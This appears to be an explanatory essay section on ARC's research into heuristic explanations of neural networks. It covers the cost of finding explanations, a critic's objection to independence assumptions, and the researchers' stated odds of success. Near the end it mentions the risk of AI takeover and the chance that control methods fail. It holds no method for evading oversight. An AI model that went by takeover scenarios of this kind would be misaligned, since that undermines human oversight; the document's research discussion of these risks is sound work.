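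### Why finding explanations might be affordable

ARC gave its basic argument in 2022, in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* If we have an exact definition of an explanation and a program that checks one, finding an explanation becomes a search guided by a score, like training. Suppose we want to explain why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in the output of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. If the explanation needs at most 175 billion numbers, there are no more possible explanations than possible models. A random search for the explanation should then take no longer than a random search for the model.

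Training makes many small improvements rather than searching at random, so the argument has to hold at each step. Whenever a small change improves the model, a change of at most the same size must be enough to update the explanation. ARC thought that if this worked for a simple search that tries small random changes, it would plausibly work for gradient descent.

Small differences in length matter, because if an explanation is just 20 bits longer than the model, a random search for it takes about a million times as long as a search for the model. ARC found that explanations can be much longer than the systems they explain. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbors. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But a correlation between distant parts of the grid might be caused by a particular pattern of 250 cells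 that travels across it, and describing that pattern could take more bits than the rules.

ARC answers that such a pattern can matter only if it occurs often enough. The glider, the best-known traveling pattern, has five live cells. If each cell starts on or off at random, a given five-by-five block has about a one in two million chance of containing a glider surrounded by empty cells. A grid in which gliders regularly arise this way must have millions of such blocks, so finding a glider by searching random blocks would take about as much work as running the simulation. In general, then, finding an explanation might take no more work than finding the model and running it.

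In 2022 ARC thought it plausible that good explanations exist and can be found, but it had neither a strong argument that this always holds nor a clear counterexample. It also noted that the explanations it needs don't have to be short or understandable to people, so finding them might be easier than what many interpretability researchers attempt. However, they must be formally valid heuristic arguments, which might be a stricter requirement.

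### Training can find things without knowing why they work

Following the training process helps only if that process reveals the reason for the result. Suppose T tries random 617-digit numbers until a test like Miller–Rabin shows that one is not prime. The test doesn't produce factors, so E can follow the whole search without learning them. T selected the number only for not being prime, and the test result already explains that, so this isn't a counterexample to ARC's conjecture. An estimator can treat the details of the factors as random.

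A real counterexample would be a behavior that a search finds by trying about 2ᵏ candidates, but whose explanation would take far more than 2ᵏ steps to find, even for someone who watched the search. Gradient descent might produce something like this, because it uses only the effect of each change on the score and doesn't need a reason why the change helps on inputs outside the training data.

The history of mathematics provides some evidence on both sides. Christiano is encouraged that mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. But explaining a pattern can take much longer than noticing it. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed the bias that now bears his name, and a detailed account of how often it holds, still dependent on unproved assumptions, came in 1994. The 141-year delay is weak evidence about how much computation an explanation takes to find,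 since few people worked on the problem and most of the necessary mathematics was developed in the meantime.

A related problem affects the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) idea of explaining a network by compressing its weights. Even if training has enough time to find weights with some special structure, an explaining algorithm may not have enough time to find the compression that exploits it. ARC considers this unclear but worth exploring. The difficulty is clearest if the "network" is an arbitrary computer program that stops after a million steps. An estimator given a random program and no advice would still have to get closer to the program's true average output as its compute grew, whatever structure the program had. That would probably require a systematic search for structure.

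Gradient descent also needs a loss landscape that leads it to good explanations. In Hilton's Boolean circuit, a search that added one fact at a time would have stopped almost immediately. Researchers have spent decades finding neural network architectures that are easy to train. Nobody has done comparable work on explanations, so there is little evidence about whether explanations can be made equally easy to train.

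### Whether independence is the right foundation

Another doubt is whether ARC is looking for the right kind of explanation. After ARC published an overview of its research plan in 2024, a critic who had come to the field from mathematics objected to the overview's diagram, which placed heuristic explanations at the root of everything else. The critic considered heuristic arguments a useful way to decide which parts of a system to treat as noise or as independent of one another, but saw only "somewhat vague associative arguments" for making them the foundation.

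The critic compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to base all of physics on cellular automata, systems like the Game of Life. Cellular automata can be interesting, and a better theory of them might help physics, without being the basis of a theory of everything. Similarly, a theory of independence might not let us determine which of two interpretations of a network is more correct, or whether a network is behaving unusually. In the critic's view, surprise accounting shows how better independence assumptions would let us measure the quality of an interpretation we already have, but not how they would help us find one.

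The critic also wanted more experiments on which independence assumptions work in practice. For example, an image network that recognizes cats must somehow represent the random-looking texture of fur, and ARC had no proposal for which quantities an explanation should treat as independent there. The critic expected trained networks to have special features, such as approximate symmetries and behavior that separates by scale, and thought theory should grow out of studying them. The critic argued that the powerful theory of phase transitions in physics began with regularities people had observed in real materials such as magnets.

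Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda that ARC had received since it began working on heuristic explanations, and said his reply didn't fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the broad idea of looking for mathematical explanations of networks, but defended narrower versions less firmly. He thought the most specific version was probably too specific and that ARC had focused on it too much. ARC had been moving toward less specific versions.

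His main argument for a mathematical approach was that interpretability based on human-readable stories had so far done little to beat simpler methods at practical tasks. The critic thought this was the wrong test for a young science, since by that standard Darwin's theory would have had no value until someone used it to breed better crops. The critic also thought interpretability had already made real discoveries about how networks store concepts and copy text.

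They also disagreed about how much to assume about networks. One reason to avoid assumptions is that training might break them, perhaps in exactly the cases that matter for safety. The critic replied that training can easily violate the assumption that a certain weight is exactly zero, but can't easily violate one that stays true after any small change to the weights. An explanation method could therefore be robust without having to work for every possible network.

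ARC's later results address only part of this critique. Cumulant propagation outperformed sampling on wide random networks, but the weights in those networks are independent, while the question about cat fur concerns structure that a network has learned.

### The stated odds

Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. His own estimate was about 0%. He admitted this might sound overconfident, but said that with so much at stake, he would have been obliged to keep working there if he had thought the chance was any higher. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York. He still thought ARC might discover some useful technique along the way.

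Christiano put the chance of success at about 10% when he returned in 2026. To succeed by his definition, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The two estimates don't necessarily show that confidence has fallen, because Matolcsi didn't specify a deadline or define success in the same way.

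ARC could be right about both bets and still run out of time, so the 10% doesn't estimate whether explanations can be found at all. Besides explanations, the list of ingredients for the plan that ARC published in 2026 includes a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, even if it is too slow to use.

Christiano defends the work as a backup to existing methods for aligning and controlling AI, which he guesses have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Including smaller benefits, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks ARC's claims are now specific enough to test, so if the project is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, sometime in 2027.
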